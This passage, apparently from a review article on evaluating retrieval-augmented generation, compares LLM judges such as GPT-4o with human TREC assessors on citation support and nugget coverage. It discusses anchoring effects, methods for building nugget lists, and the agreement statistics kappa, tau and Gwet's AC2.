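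Seeing the model's label may also have made the assessors' labels more accurate, not merely closer to the model's. For example, a label of "full support" may prompt an assessor to reread a passage and find a detail they missed. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations. It also cannot show that seeing the label caused the increase, because no topic appeared in both conditions and the 14 post-edited topics may have been easier to label.

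System-level tau for precision was lower with post-editing (0.792) than from scratch (0.884), even though the labels agreed more often and both per-topic and pooled tau were higher. Averaging over 14 topics cancels out fewer errors than averaging over 22, which could account for much of the drop. Recomputing the from-scratch tau on random sets of 14 topics would be an easy way to check. The assessors' labels gave the same run the highest precision on both sets of topics. GPT-4o's labels also put that run first on the from-scratch topics, but fifth on the post-edited ones.

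Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested anchoring directly. They recruited 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccine decisions in New York during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people tagged each quote, and the researchers kept a tag if at least three chose it. One group worked without help, while other groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4 as text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or already highlighted on the screen. All groups tagged the same 200 New York quotes, so differences between quotes could not explain the result.

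The majority of annotators chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw suggestions. This made GPT-4 look far more accurate. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as text. The score of Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its suggestions. Annotators did not work faster with suggestions, but most groups reported more confidence in their answers.

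Anchoring also changed what the labels appeared to show. Unassisted annotators gave four quotes the tag for people who based vaccine decisions on data, compared with 19 when annotators had GPT-4's suggestions.

We can't assume this effect is the same size at TREC. The experiment's tags were subjective, unassisted annotators often disagreed about them, and the annotators were crowdworkers. NIST's assessors were trained and could settle most questions by reading a short passage. They also rejected GPT-4o's label in 28% of the post-edited cases, usually in favour of a lower one. But the experiment shows that a person's approval of a model's label is weaker evidence than a label the person chose independently.

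*WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how texts reveal attributes of their speakers, avoids the problem by showing annotators the model's output only after they have made an initial judgement. Researchers can then compare two independent labels and still use the model to catch oversights. In several cases, the model found examples that the annotators had missed at first.

Evidence from relevance assessment gives little reason to think that post-editing improves labels. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* cites experiments in which assessors edited UMBRELA's relevance labels or worked on passages it had filtered. Neither arrangement had an obvious advantage over using UMBRELA alone.

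### Who was right when they disagreed?

The assessors' labels have been the standard for comparison so far. To check those labels, Thakur and colleagues sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in all, and had another person label them from scratch. They also gave the same disagreements to Llama 3.1 405B, a larger model from Meta, with the same prompt GPT-4o had received.

| Condition | Independent annotator matched GPT-4o | Independent annotator matched the NIST assessor | Kappa with GPT-4o | Kappa with the assessor |
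|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 51% | 31% | 0.29 | −0.03 |
| Post-editing | 52% | 37% | 0.27 | 0.07 |

In the remaining 18% and 11% of cases, the independent annotator chose the one label that neither side had used.

Some of the assessors' errors were oversights. One assessor chose "no support" for a sentence saying that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Another marked a sentence about Swift dating Harry Styles as fully supported, although the cited passage did not support it. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on what they already knew about a topic.

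GPT-4o made different mistakes. It confused related terms, such as police and security specialists. It sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence and rated it fully supported when the passage supported only part of it. It also chose "partial support" for passages that shared a theme with the sentence but supported none of it.

These results are a good reason to doubt that the human label is always correct. They do not give the accuracy of either side, because the sample contains only disagreements. From scratch, the assessor and GPT-4o agreed on 56% of the labels, and the independent annotator saw none of those. Suppose the independent annotator is always right and would confirm a share $a$ of the agreed labels. If the sample is representative of all disagreements, then

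$$\text{accuracy of GPT-4o} = 0.56a + 0.44 \times 0.51$$

$$\text{accuracy of the assessors} = 0.56a + 0.44 \times 0.31$$

If $a$ is 1, GPT-4o is right 78% of the time and the assessors 70%; if $a$ is 0.6, these fall to 56% and 47%. The sample doesn't measure $a$, but it does show that GPT-4o is right more often than the assessors by about nine percentage points, whatever $a$ is, if one accepts a single person's labels as the truth.

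The independent annotator was evidently lenient, giving full support to 50% of the sample, while GPT-4o gave partial support to about half of it and the assessors gave no support to 47%. When GPT-4o disagreed with assessors who had labeled from scratch, it gave the higher label 70% of the time. A lenient third person would therefore tend to agree with GPT-4o even without reading more carefully than the assessor.

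The kappas cover only cases in which the assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. The excluded cases, where they agreed, are the ones on which a third person would most likely have agreed with both. A kappa of −0.03 therefore does not mean that two people agree no better than chance about support in general.

Llama agreed with GPT-4o much more than the independent person did, with kappas of 0.60 and 0.46. Its kappas with the assessors were −0.20 and −0.06. This is weak evidence for LLM judges, although Thakur and colleagues count it in their favour. Both models chose "partial support" for about half of the sample, and a shared tendency to choose that label can make them agree even when it is wrong.

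### Results with other and newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models might do better. The 2025 RAG track repeated the experiment with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 17 longer topics. NIST's assessors again labelled only the first citation of each sentence. Upadhyay and colleagues describe the judge as a reliable substitute for human assessment at the level of whole runs. Calculated from their tables for the 55 runs with both human and automatic scores, system-level tau is about 0.82 for precision and 0.84 for citation recall.

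These values are somewhat lower than the from-scratch values of 2024, but the basic result holds with another model. The lower values do not show that GPT-OSS is the worse judge, because the topics and systems were new and there were fewer topics. The leniency also remained, with GPT-OSS scoring almost every run higher than the assessors did, again by unequal amounts. The top run, no-llm-refined, had a precision of 0.84 according to the assessors and 0.95 according to GPT-OSS, while another run, lg_nt_q4d12l3_c, went from 0.49 to 0.80.

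*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) gives a weaker result for a second TREC track from 2025, which evaluated reports written from news stories in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. The track's automatic judge, based on Llama 3 70B, had a system-level tau of 0.663 with the human evaluation of sentence support. Tau fell to 0.521 in a version that penalises swaps between close systems less, which suggests that the judge also misordered systems that were further apart. The judge was again lenient, giving one run a support score of 0.971, the highest on the short reports, while the human evaluation gave the same run 0.475.

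Several things could explain the lower value. The judge was an older, smaller model, and many of the documents were not in English. The track also had a stricter rule, under which a sentence counted as supported only if each of its citations fully supported it. One wrong label out of three could change the sentence's result.

The human reference was also incomplete. An error in distributing the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 support labels unassigned, and the organisers filled the gaps with labels from GPT-5 Mini. On a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged, this model had a precision and recall of about 0.81. To see how much the gaps mattered, Lawrie and colleagues also computed the rankings with every missing label set to the same value. Tau with the ranking they used, which included the GPT-5 Mini labels, was 0.482 when the missing labels were all "supported" and 0.905 when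 they were all "not supported". Because the reference itself is so uncertain, a tau of 0.663 is weak evidence of how good the judge was.

The clearest change with newer models is that they err by being too strict, rejecting claims that people accept. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* attributes GPT-5.2's strictness to the label for overstated claims, which the model applied to borderline cases that an annotator had accepted. *EJAI* (2026), which evaluates an AI system for questions about data centres and environmental justice, compared GPT-4o and a newer model, Astra, with human raters on 185 claims. Astra alone flagged 18 claims as unfaithful to their sources, but both human raters had accepted 15 of them.

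The newer judge did not score higher on both measures of agreement. When *EJAI* combined each judge with the two human raters, raw agreement among the three on faithfulness was 89.5% with GPT-4o and 86.3% with Astra. Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was slightly higher with Astra (0.29) than with GPT-4o (0.25). The two human raters alone reached a kappa of only 0.34.

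Both studies compare labels rather than rankings of many systems, so they don't show whether strict judges produce a higher tau than lenient ones. In *EJAI*, Astra rejected 15 claims against the judgment of both raters, and it raised the same objection, about the claim's scope, to 11 of them across different versions of the system. Strictness of this kind can change how the versions rank only if it lowers some versions' scores more than others.

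## Ranking experiments on whether answers cover the required facts

An automatic coverage score can differ from a human one because the lists of required facts (nuggets) differ or because the judges disagree about which listed facts an answer contains. A few experiments have tried to separate these causes.

### The nugget method

NIST first tried the method in a pilot with eight systems and 25 questions, such as "What is mold?" and "Who is Colin Powell?". Voorhees describes the pilot in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*. For each question, an assessor used the systems' responses and a prepared definition to write a list of nuggets. Each nugget had to be specific enough for a yes-or-no decision on whether a response contained it. The assessor marked a nugget as vital if a definition could not be good without it, and then checked every response against the list. TREC adopted the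 method for its 2003 question-answering track, where definition questions were one of three types, according to NIST's *Overview*.

For "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets, of which three were vital: Reeve was an actor, had an accident and received treatment. One response contained two of the vital nuggets, so its recall was 2/3. It also mentioned Reeve's activism, but that nugget wasn't vital, so it didn't affect recall.

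Recall alone would reward a system for returning everything it could find, so the pilot also needed some form of precision. Assessors found that counting all the facts in a response was unworkable. For example, a mention of Reeve starring in ABC's remake of *Rear Window* on Sunday has no clear number of facts. Voorhees used length instead, allowing 100 characters for each nugget found and deducting points for anything longer.

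Two assessors judged every question, each using their own list of required facts. Their rankings of the eight systems differed only in the order of two systems with nearly equal scores, which gives a tau of 0.93. When the same assessors gave each response an overall mark without a list, tau between their rankings was only 0.71. The sample is small and the systems' scores varied widely, but the result suggests that people can write different lists and still rank systems similarly.

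### How AutoNuggetizer works

For the TREC 2024 RAG track, Pradeep and colleagues automated the method with a program called AutoNuggetizer. It has four steps:

1. UMBRELA, the LLM relevance judge, selects passages that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages in batches and updates a list of nuggets after each batch. A nugget has 1 to 12 words, and the list can have at most 30 nuggets.
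3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", meaning useful but not essential. The program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o reads a system's answer with up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether the answer states each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

The main measure is the strict vital score:

$$V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully states}}{\text{vital nuggets on the list}}$$

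Unlike the 2003 score, this one has no penalty for length, although TREC limited answers to 400 words.

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes the full nugget lists for a question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. The table shows the nine vital nuggets of the 15 in the automatic list, slightly reworded, with GPT-4o's labels for one answer.

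| Vital nugget: African rulers... | Does the answer state it? |
|---|---|
| captured slaves and sold them to Europeans | fully |
| waged wars to capture more slaves | no |
| exchanged slaves for firearms | partly |
| were crucial for the scale of the trade | fully |
| became more involved because of European demand | partly |
| captured slaves in raids and wars | partly |
| controlled a significant supply of captives | fully |
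| took captives to slave forts on the coast | fully |
| traded slaves for textiles and ironware | no |

The answer fully states four of the nine, so its strict vital score is 4/9, or 0.44. A NIST assessor scored the same answer with a different list, which had 18 nuggets, six of them vital. The assessor found one of the six in the answer, that African rulers sold slaves to European traders, so the score was 1/6, or 0.17.

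This example shows both causes of disagreement. On the assessor's list, the nugget that rulers encouraged European traders to come to their ports was vital, and the exchange of slaves for firearms was only "okay". The automatic list left out the nugget about rulers. The nugget about coastal forts was vital and identically worded on both lists, but GPT-4o found it in the answer and the assessor did not. The assessor's judgment was reasonable, because the answer says that captives were taken to the coast but doesn't mention forts. GPT-4o was stricter about firearms. The assessor accepted the answer's mention of guns as a full statement of that nugget, while GPT-4o considered it partial.

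### Results of the 2024 experiment

NIST's assessors produced two kinds of human reference. For 36 topics, they edited a draft of 30 nuggets that GPT-4o had written from passages they considered relevant. They could add, remove or combine nuggets, and they decided which were vital. This took about an hour per topic. For 20 other topics, they wrote the lists themselves, which took about two and a half hours per topic. In both cases, the assessor responsible for the list then matched it to the answers without seeing any model output.

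Pradeep and colleagues compared these scores with fully automatic ones for 45 runs:

| Human reference | Topics | System-level tau, vital nuggets | System-level tau, all nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited lists | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited lists, fewer topics | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Fully manual lists | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

The 45 runs form 990 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.887 means that about 56 pairs are in the wrong order, compared with about 135 for a tau of 0.727. Part of this difference comes from the smaller number of topics, since cutting the first comparison to 20 topics raises the count to about 86. The number of topics doesn't explain the other 49 or so pairs.

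Pradeep and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's draft may have anchored the assessors who edited it. If so, the edited lists would resemble GPT-4o's own, and the 0.887 would overstate how well the automatic method agrees with people working independently. The assessors spent an hour on each topic, so they probably did more than approve the draft, but even careful editors may not think of facts that it omits. The 20 manual topics may also have been harder to score. No topic had both kinds of list, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The 0.727 is therefore the safer estimate of how closely the automatic method follows unaided human judgment.

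Agreement was much weaker below the system level. Across both references and both scores, per-topic tau ranged from 0.360 to 0.539 and pooled tau from 0.297 to 0.438. The per-topic values mean that, on a single topic, the automatic scores put roughly 68% to 77% of pairs in the same order as the assessors, again ignoring ties.

The earlier report by Pradeep and colleagues covers the first 21 topics with edited lists, for which tau was 0.783 at the system level, 0.518 per topic and 0.324 pooled. Once the assessors had finished 36 topics, system-level tau had risen to 0.887, but per-topic tau had fallen slightly to 0.490 and pooled tau was almost unchanged at 0.328. System-level tau rose because more of the automatic scores' errors cancelled out across topics, not because the scores had become more accurate on individual questions.

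### The list or the matching?

To find the source of the disagreement, Pradeep and colleagues kept the assessors' edited nugget lists and automated only the matching, so GPT-4o and the assessors checked the same answers for the same nuggets.

| Who made the list | Who matched it to the answers | Per-topic tau | Pooled tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 0.490 | 0.328 |
| GPT-4o, edited by assessors | GPT-4o | 0.662 | 0.599 |

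The human scores and the matching model are the same in both rows, so the increase must come from the list, but making the list involves several decisions. In the fully automatic version, UMBRELA also chose the passages and GPT-4o labeled which nuggets were vital. This version's lists were longer than the edited ones (about 18 nuggets instead of 14) and had a larger share of nuggets labeled vital (66% instead of 61%).

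When the two judges share a list, pooled tau rises more than per-topic tau, probably because pooled tau also depends on how hard each topic's list is, and sharing the list makes that difficulty the same for both judges.

Using the assessors' list closes about a third of the gap between the automatic method's per-topic tau and a perfect 1, and about 40% of the gap in pooled tau. GPT-4o's errors explain only part of the remaining gap, because a second assessor matching the same list would presumably have disagreed with the first in places. The experiment did not include a second assessor. It also did not have people match GPT-4o's lists to the answers, which would have shown whether the matching matters less when the list is automatic.

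Sharing a list of facts raises agreement between the assessor and GPT-4o even if the list is poor. If the assessor marks a trivial fact as vital, both will penalise answers that omit it. The per-topic tau of 0.662 therefore shows how well GPT-4o applies an assessor's list, but not whether another expert would have chosen the same facts.

The result still has a practical use. An assessor writes one list per topic, but matching it to 45 runs takes more than 600 decisions. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that people write the list and a model do the matching. This would save much of the labour, and people would still do the step where human judgment makes a large difference.

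The 2025 RAG track divided the work further. Upadhyay and colleagues compared fully human scores with three versions that all used GPT-4.1 for the matching. On the strict vital score, the automatic scores of individual answers moved closer to the assessors' with each step that people took over. The rankings of whole systems changed much less. The values in this table are calculated from the rounded scores of the 20 runs that the assessors scored, on 22 topics:

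| What people contributed | System-level tau-b |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.82 |
| relevance labels for the passages | 0.78 |
| relevance labels and edited nugget lists | 0.84 |

With 20 runs, one reversed pair changes tau by about 0.01, so the best and worst versions differ by only a few pairs. The benefit of edited lists did not extend to Upadhyay and colleagues' second score, the share of a question's subtopics for which the answer fully states at least one nugget. On this score, the system ranking agreed less with the human ranking when GPT-4.1 matched answers against edited lists than when it matched them against automatic lists based on the same relevance labels.

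### How strict was GPT-4o?

When both sides use the same list, their labels can be compared nugget by nugget. Pradeep and colleagues report how often the assessors and GPT-4o chose each label, as a percentage of all combinations of answer and nugget:

| List | Judge | Not stated | Partly stated | Fully stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | assessors | 57.9 | 6.6 | 35.6 |
| Edited | GPT-4o | 54.1 | 18.7 | 27.2 |
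| Fully manual | assessors | 62.9 | 3.5 | 33.6 |
| Fully manual | GPT-4o | 57.8 | 17.6 | 24.6 |

In their confusion matrices, the two judges agreed on "not stated" in 47.6% of cases with the edited lists and on "fully stated" in 23.8%. With the fully manual lists, these figures were 54.0% and 22.1%. The judges rarely agreed on "partly stated", which the assessors hardly used.

GPT-4o therefore confirmed only about two thirds of the nuggets that the assessors considered fully stated. Its "fully stated" labels were more reliable: the assessors agreed with 88% of them on the edited lists and 90% on the manual ones. Someone using GPT-4o to check what an answer covers could mostly trust the nuggets it finds but would miss many others.

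Pradeep and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o was somewhat stricter than the assessors, whereas it was more lenient than them on support. But the difference is small. On the edited lists, GPT-4o gave a lower label than the assessor in at least 11.8% of cases and a higher one in at least 10.3%. It used "not stated" less often than the assessors did, and was stricter mainly in choosing "partly stated" where an assessor gave full credit.

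How much this matters depends on the scoring rule. If partly stated nuggets earn half a point, the assessors' labels on the edited lists average 0.39 and GPT-4o's average 0.37. Under strict scoring, where partly stated nuggets earn nothing, the averages are 0.36 and 0.27. A team that compared GPT-4o's strict scores with those from human assessors would think its system had lost a quarter of its coverage.

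Pradeep and colleagues warn that another model or prompt might behave differently, and the 2025 results show that LLM judges do vary in how strictly they judge coverage. According to the tables in Upadhyay and colleagues, GPT-4.1 with edited lists gave all 20 runs a higher strict vital score than the assessors did, by 0.03 to 0.16 and by 0.09 on average. The questions were longer that year and the nuggets were new, so the change of model may not be the only reason the results changed.

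### DoGMaTiQ: nuggets as questions and answers

A program that writes nuggets as short statements could count the same fact twice if sources express it differently, such as when one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres. *DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that writes each nugget as a question with one or more acceptable answers, so both heights belong to the same question. This format also suits collections in several languages, because the question can be in English while the evidence is in Arabic or Chinese.

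DoGMaTiQ has Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, summarise each retrieved document and write one to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary. It then groups questions that mean the same thing, picks one wording for each group and removes answers that look wrong or contradict the others. It also marks whether a report must give all the answers to a question or only one. Finally, a classifier ranks the questions on 19 criteria, such as clarity and relevance to the user's request, and keeps the top 20. Li and colleagues trained this classifier to tell human-written nuggets from machine-written ones that matched no human-written nugget.

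They tested the lists on reports from two TREC tracks, RAGTIME in 2025 and its predecessor NeuCLIR in 2024. The RAGTIME test used 59 runs and 16 topics. An LLM judge called Auto-ARGUE matched every list to the reports, and the table shows system-level tau against two kinds of reference. People wrote the nuggets for both, but Auto-ARGUE matched them to the reports in one and people matched them in the other.

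| Nugget list used for the automatic score | RAGTIME: human lists, automatic matching | RAGTIME: fully human | NeuCLIR: fully human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoGMaTiQ | 0.734 | 0.505 | 0.586 |
| Random choice from DoGMaTiQ's candidates | 0.591 | 0.372 | 0.552 |
| GINGER, a program that lists statements | 0.640 | 0.421 | not tested |
| Human-written | the reference itself | 0.578 | 0.630 |

The 0.734 measures only the effect of changing the list, because the same judge did the matching on both sides. Any bias in Auto-ARGUE, such as overrating reports in a certain style, affects both rankings and can make them more alike. The 0.505 better indicates how closely a fully automatic evaluation agrees with people. It means about 75% of the pairs of runs are in the same order in both rankings, ignoring ties.

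Li and colleagues treat the result with human-written lists as the best that can be expected from an automatic list. DoGMaTiQ does well by that standard, since replacing the human lists with its own lowers tau by only 0.07 on RAGTIME and 0.04 on NeuCLIR. But tau is far below 1 with automatic matching even when the lists are human-written, so most of the system-level shortfall on these two tracks arises after the list is finished, from Auto-ARGUE's errors and any inconsistency in the human matching. In the 2024 RAG track, by contrast, the list was a major source of disagreement on single topics, while system-level agreement was high even with automatic lists.

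The values may be lower partly because Lawrie and colleagues collected RAGTIME's human annotations without using an LLM, so no machine draft could have biased the reference towards the automatic lists. Auto-ARGUE is another source of variation. An earlier test of human-written lists on NeuCLIR gave a tau of 0.73, but Li and colleagues got 0.63 when they repeated it. They attribute the drop to randomness in the model's output and to later, stricter versions of Auto-ARGUE. This drop of 0.10 is larger than the loss from replacing the human lists with DoGMaTiQ's.

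Which model wrote the nuggets also mattered, though not consistently. With Llama 3.3 70B instead of Claude, tau on RAGTIME fell from 0.734 to 0.319 against human lists with automatic matching. Li and colleagues suspect this is partly because ten of the runs came from a system that also used Llama. Against fully human scores, however, both versions had a tau of 0.505 and differed most clearly on a variant of tau that gives more weight to the top of the ranking (0.287 with Llama and 0.383 with Claude).

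### Different lists, similar rankings

Two lists of questions can rank systems similarly even when few of the questions match. For a NeuCLIR topic on the Murchison meteorite, Li and colleagues paired each of ten human-written questions with the closest one from DoGMaTiQ. Only two pairs clearly matched, including one about where the meteorite fell. In another pair, the human question was what the discovery of sugars in the meteorite suggests about the origin of life, while DoGMaTiQ's was which method had been used to find them. A report could easily answer one and not the other. Such differences raise or lower scores on single topics, where Li and colleagues found wide scatter, but over many topics a system that covers its subject well tends to score well on either list.

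A high system-level tau is therefore fairly weak evidence that a list contains the right facts. On NeuCLIR, questions chosen at random from DoGMaTiQ's candidates had a tau within 0.04 of the carefully selected list's, although on RAGTIME the random questions did much worse.

In *Too Many Questions*, Dietz, Farzi and colleagues (2026) had a model write lists of nuggets from the query alone. They used three TREC tracks from 2025 to compare these lists with others based on good answers, or on what better answers contained and worse ones lacked. No method was best on all three tracks. The lists written from the query alone ranked systems surprisingly well on two tracks, often with only five questions per topic, but did poorly on DRAGUN, where systems give readers background for judging whether a news article is trustworthy.

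Dietz and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions are so easy that a model can guess what a good answer needs without searching, or because the organisers used language models to develop the topics. The second explanation is plausible for the RAG track, where Upadhyay and colleagues generated the questions automatically from groups of related search queries and had models draft the nuggets that assessors edited.

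## Claim-by-claim comparisons of judges with human annotators

The TREC ranking experiments needed thousands of human labels for 45 runs that had all answered the same questions, which few research groups can afford. The cheaper and more common design is to have people label a sample of claims and count how often the judge gives the same label. Researchers report the result as accuracy, meaning the share of claims on which the judge matches the human label, or as Cohen's kappa. If two annotators agree on a share $p_o$ of the claims, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance given how often each uses each label, then

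$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

### Four recent audits

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 14 language models answer 222 questions about medical guidelines and told them to attach a verbatim quotation to every claim. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, classified whether the quotations supported all, part or none of each claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 recommended low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation, but its quotation gave no starting date, so the claim had only partial support.

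In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested five training methods meant to make answers more factual. They scored the answers with VeriScore, a program that extracts claims and checks each against ten web search results. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* used three judges to check 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video.

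In *DocScope*, Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about long PDF documents and had them list the facts behind each answer. The judge is prompted to label each fact in a human-written list, so its decisions are closer to judgments of coverage than of support.

| Audit | Human-labelled sample | How the claims were chosen | Agreement between people | Agreement of judges with people |
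|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 70 claims | 30 fully, 30 partially and 10 not supported, according to the judge | kappa 0.85 | kappa 0.86 and 0.81 |
| Amatya and colleagues | 300 claims | equal numbers for each combination of VeriScore verdict and relevance label | 78%, kappa 0.50 | kappa 0.58 and 0.49 |
| *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* | 102 and 101 claims | half supported and half unsupported, according to Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8% on 49 shared claims | 80.4% to 95.0% |
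| Feng and colleagues | not given | not given | alpha 0.61 | kappa 0.77 to 0.88 |

Krippendorff's alpha, in the last row, corrects for chance as kappa does but allows any number of annotators and missing labels.

A judge's kappa is hard to interpret without the kappa between two human annotators. The clinical judge agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. So did VeriScore, although its kappas were much lower. Amatya and colleagues emphasise a higher kappa of 0.65 between VeriScore and the annotators' consensus, but this excludes every claim on which the two annotators disagreed, and those were presumably the hardest. Feng and colleagues compared their judges with the majority label, which removes some individual mistakes and may explain why the judges scored so high when the annotators' alpha was only 0.61.

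Feng and colleagues also tested judges on two other tasks, and the judges did better on the one where people agreed more. For marking the relevant regions of a page, alpha among people was 0.53 and the judges' kappas ranged from 0.63 to 0.82. For checking final answers, alpha was 0.89 and the kappas ranged from 0.92 to 0.95.

In the multimodal audit, each annotator labelled a different sample after the first 49 claims. All three judges agreed more with the second annotator than with the first, but the samples don't show whether the second annotator was more like the judges or labelled easier claims.

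Both the clinical judge and VeriScore were stricter than the human annotators. The two clinical annotators disagreed with the judge 14 times in total, and gave the higher label each time. Of the 30 claims the judge had called partially supported, one annotator upgraded four and the other upgraded five. If those rates held for all partially supported claims, the share of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims with full support would rise from 38% to between 46% and 48%. GPT-5-mini's share would rise only from 79% to about 82%, because it had far fewer partially supported claims.

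VeriScore's strictness had a larger effect. Where the two annotators gave the same label, they agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates held generally, a model with a measured precision of 0.35, about the level of the untrained model on biographies, would have a true precision of about 0.57. The annotators also agreed that 24 of the 300 extracted items weren't claims. For example, VeriScore sometimes extracts a bare song title and counts it as a supported claim.

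### Choosing claims by the judge's verdict

Three of these audits used a judge's verdicts to choose the claims, because unsupported claims can be rare. The three judges in the multimodal audit rejected between 3.7% and 18.7% of all claims, so a random sample of 100 might contain only four rejected ones.

But balanced samples make it hard to see what a judge misses. The second annotator in that audit found 46 unsupported claims, and Gemini 3 Flash had rejected all of them. This is weak evidence that Gemini catches every unsupported claim, because the sample included only about 50 claims that it had accepted, and accepted claims make up most of the full dataset.

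Suppose a judge rejects 50 of 1,000 claims, 45 of them correctly, and 2% of the 950 claims it accepts are unsupported. The judge has then missed 19 claims and caught 45 of the 64 unsupported ones, or 70%. More than a third of random samples of 50 accepted claims would contain none of the 19 it missed.

Amatya and colleagues warn that agreement on their balanced sample is not the same as agreement on all claims. Researchers can correct part of the difference by weighting each group of claims by its share of the full dataset, but weighting cannot help much if the sample contains too few accepted claims to estimate a small error rate.

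### Blind labels and endorsements

The annotators in the clinical and VeriScore audits worked blind, without seeing the judge's labels. A quicker method is to show people each of the judge's verdicts and ask whether they accept it. The share they accept is called the endorsement rate.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, studied when language models should use tools such as web search. GPT-4o split the models' answers into claims and checked them online. Wu and colleagues describe their human check of this judge as limited and report "high class-imbalanced raw endorsement", meaning that the endorsement rate was high but not corrected for chance, and that one verdict was much more common than the other.

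A high rate of endorsement is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. Suppose a judge accepts 95 of 100 claims, ten of them false, and correctly rejects the other five. An annotator who sees the verdicts and looks up only the claims that sound odd might catch two of the ten errors and endorse 98% of the verdicts. A careful annotator who labeled the claims without seeing the verdicts would agree with the judge on 90%. Someone who approved every verdict without reading the claims would endorse 100%.

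People also tend to accept what they are shown, as the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues found, so an endorsement rate is likely to be higher than agreement measured blind. Researchers who can collect only endorsements could reverse some verdicts before showing them and report how many of the reversed ones people rejected.

### Two samples with 90% agreement

Even blind labels can give very different kappas for the same accuracy. Suppose people and a judge label 100 claims in each of two samples (the numbers are invented):

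| Human label | Sample 1: judge accepts | Sample 1: judge rejects | Sample 2: judge accepts | Sample 2: judge rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 85 | 5 | 45 | 5 |
| Not supported | 5 | 5 | 5 | 45 |

The judge matches the human label on 90 claims in both samples. In sample 1, people and the judge each call 90% of the claims supported, so they would agree by chance on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. In sample 2, they would agree by chance on 50%. The two kappas are

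$$\kappa_1 = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44, \qquad \kappa_2 = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

Tau-b gives the same values, because it equals kappa whenever the judge and the humans use each label equally often:

$$\tau_{b,1} = \frac{85 \times 5 - 5 \times 5}{90 \times 10} = 0.44, \qquad \tau_{b,2} = \frac{45 \times 45 - 5 \times 5}{50 \times 50} = 0.80$$

The lower kappa partly reflects a real weakness. In sample 1, the judge finds only 5 of the 10 unsupported claims, while in sample 2 it finds 45 of 50. Accuracy does not show this difference, which matters to anyone who wants to catch unsupported claims.

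But kappa also changes with the mix of claims, even when the judge stays the same. The judge in sample 2 is right about 90% of supported claims and 90% of unsupported ones. If it labelled 100 claims, 90 of them supported, it would still be right about 90 of the 100, but kappa would fall from 0.80 to 0.59. It would reject 18 claims, half of them wrongly. So a kappa from a balanced sample doesn't apply to the full dataset, and kappas from audits with different sampling rules aren't directly comparable.

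Kappa is also unstable when one label is rare. If the judge in sample 1 had found seven of the ten unsupported claims instead of five, kappa would have risen from 0.44 to 0.59.

### The case for Gwet's AC2

Some researchers see kappa's drop in skewed samples as a fault of the coefficient. In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025) evaluated legal search systems at Bloomberg, where most answers got the same rating for hallucination. They argue that Krippendorff's alpha underestimates agreement in such data because its estimate of chance agreement is too high. They recommend Kilem Gwet's AC2 coefficient, which depends less on how common each label is.

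With two labels, AC2 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. If $\pi$ is the share of claims called supported, averaged over the two annotators, then

$$p_e = 2\pi(1 - \pi)$$

In sample 1, $\pi$ is 0.9 and chance agreement is 18% instead of kappa's 82%, so AC2 is (0.90 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18) = 0.88. In sample 2, chance agreement is 50% under both formulas, so AC2 is 0.80, the same as kappa. The judge therefore scores slightly higher on AC2 in sample 1 than in sample 2, which fits the view that 90% agreement shouldn't look poor just because most claims are supported.

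However, AC2 can give a high score to a judge that accepts every claim. In sample 1, such a judge would be right about the 90 supported claims and miss all ten unsupported ones. Its kappa would be 0, but its AC2 would be 0.89, slightly higher than for the judge that found half of the unsupported claims. This is a serious weakness because the purpose of a support judge is usually to find the rare unsupported claims. Reporting the share of unsupported claims that the judge finds, and the share of its rejections that people confirm, avoids the problem.

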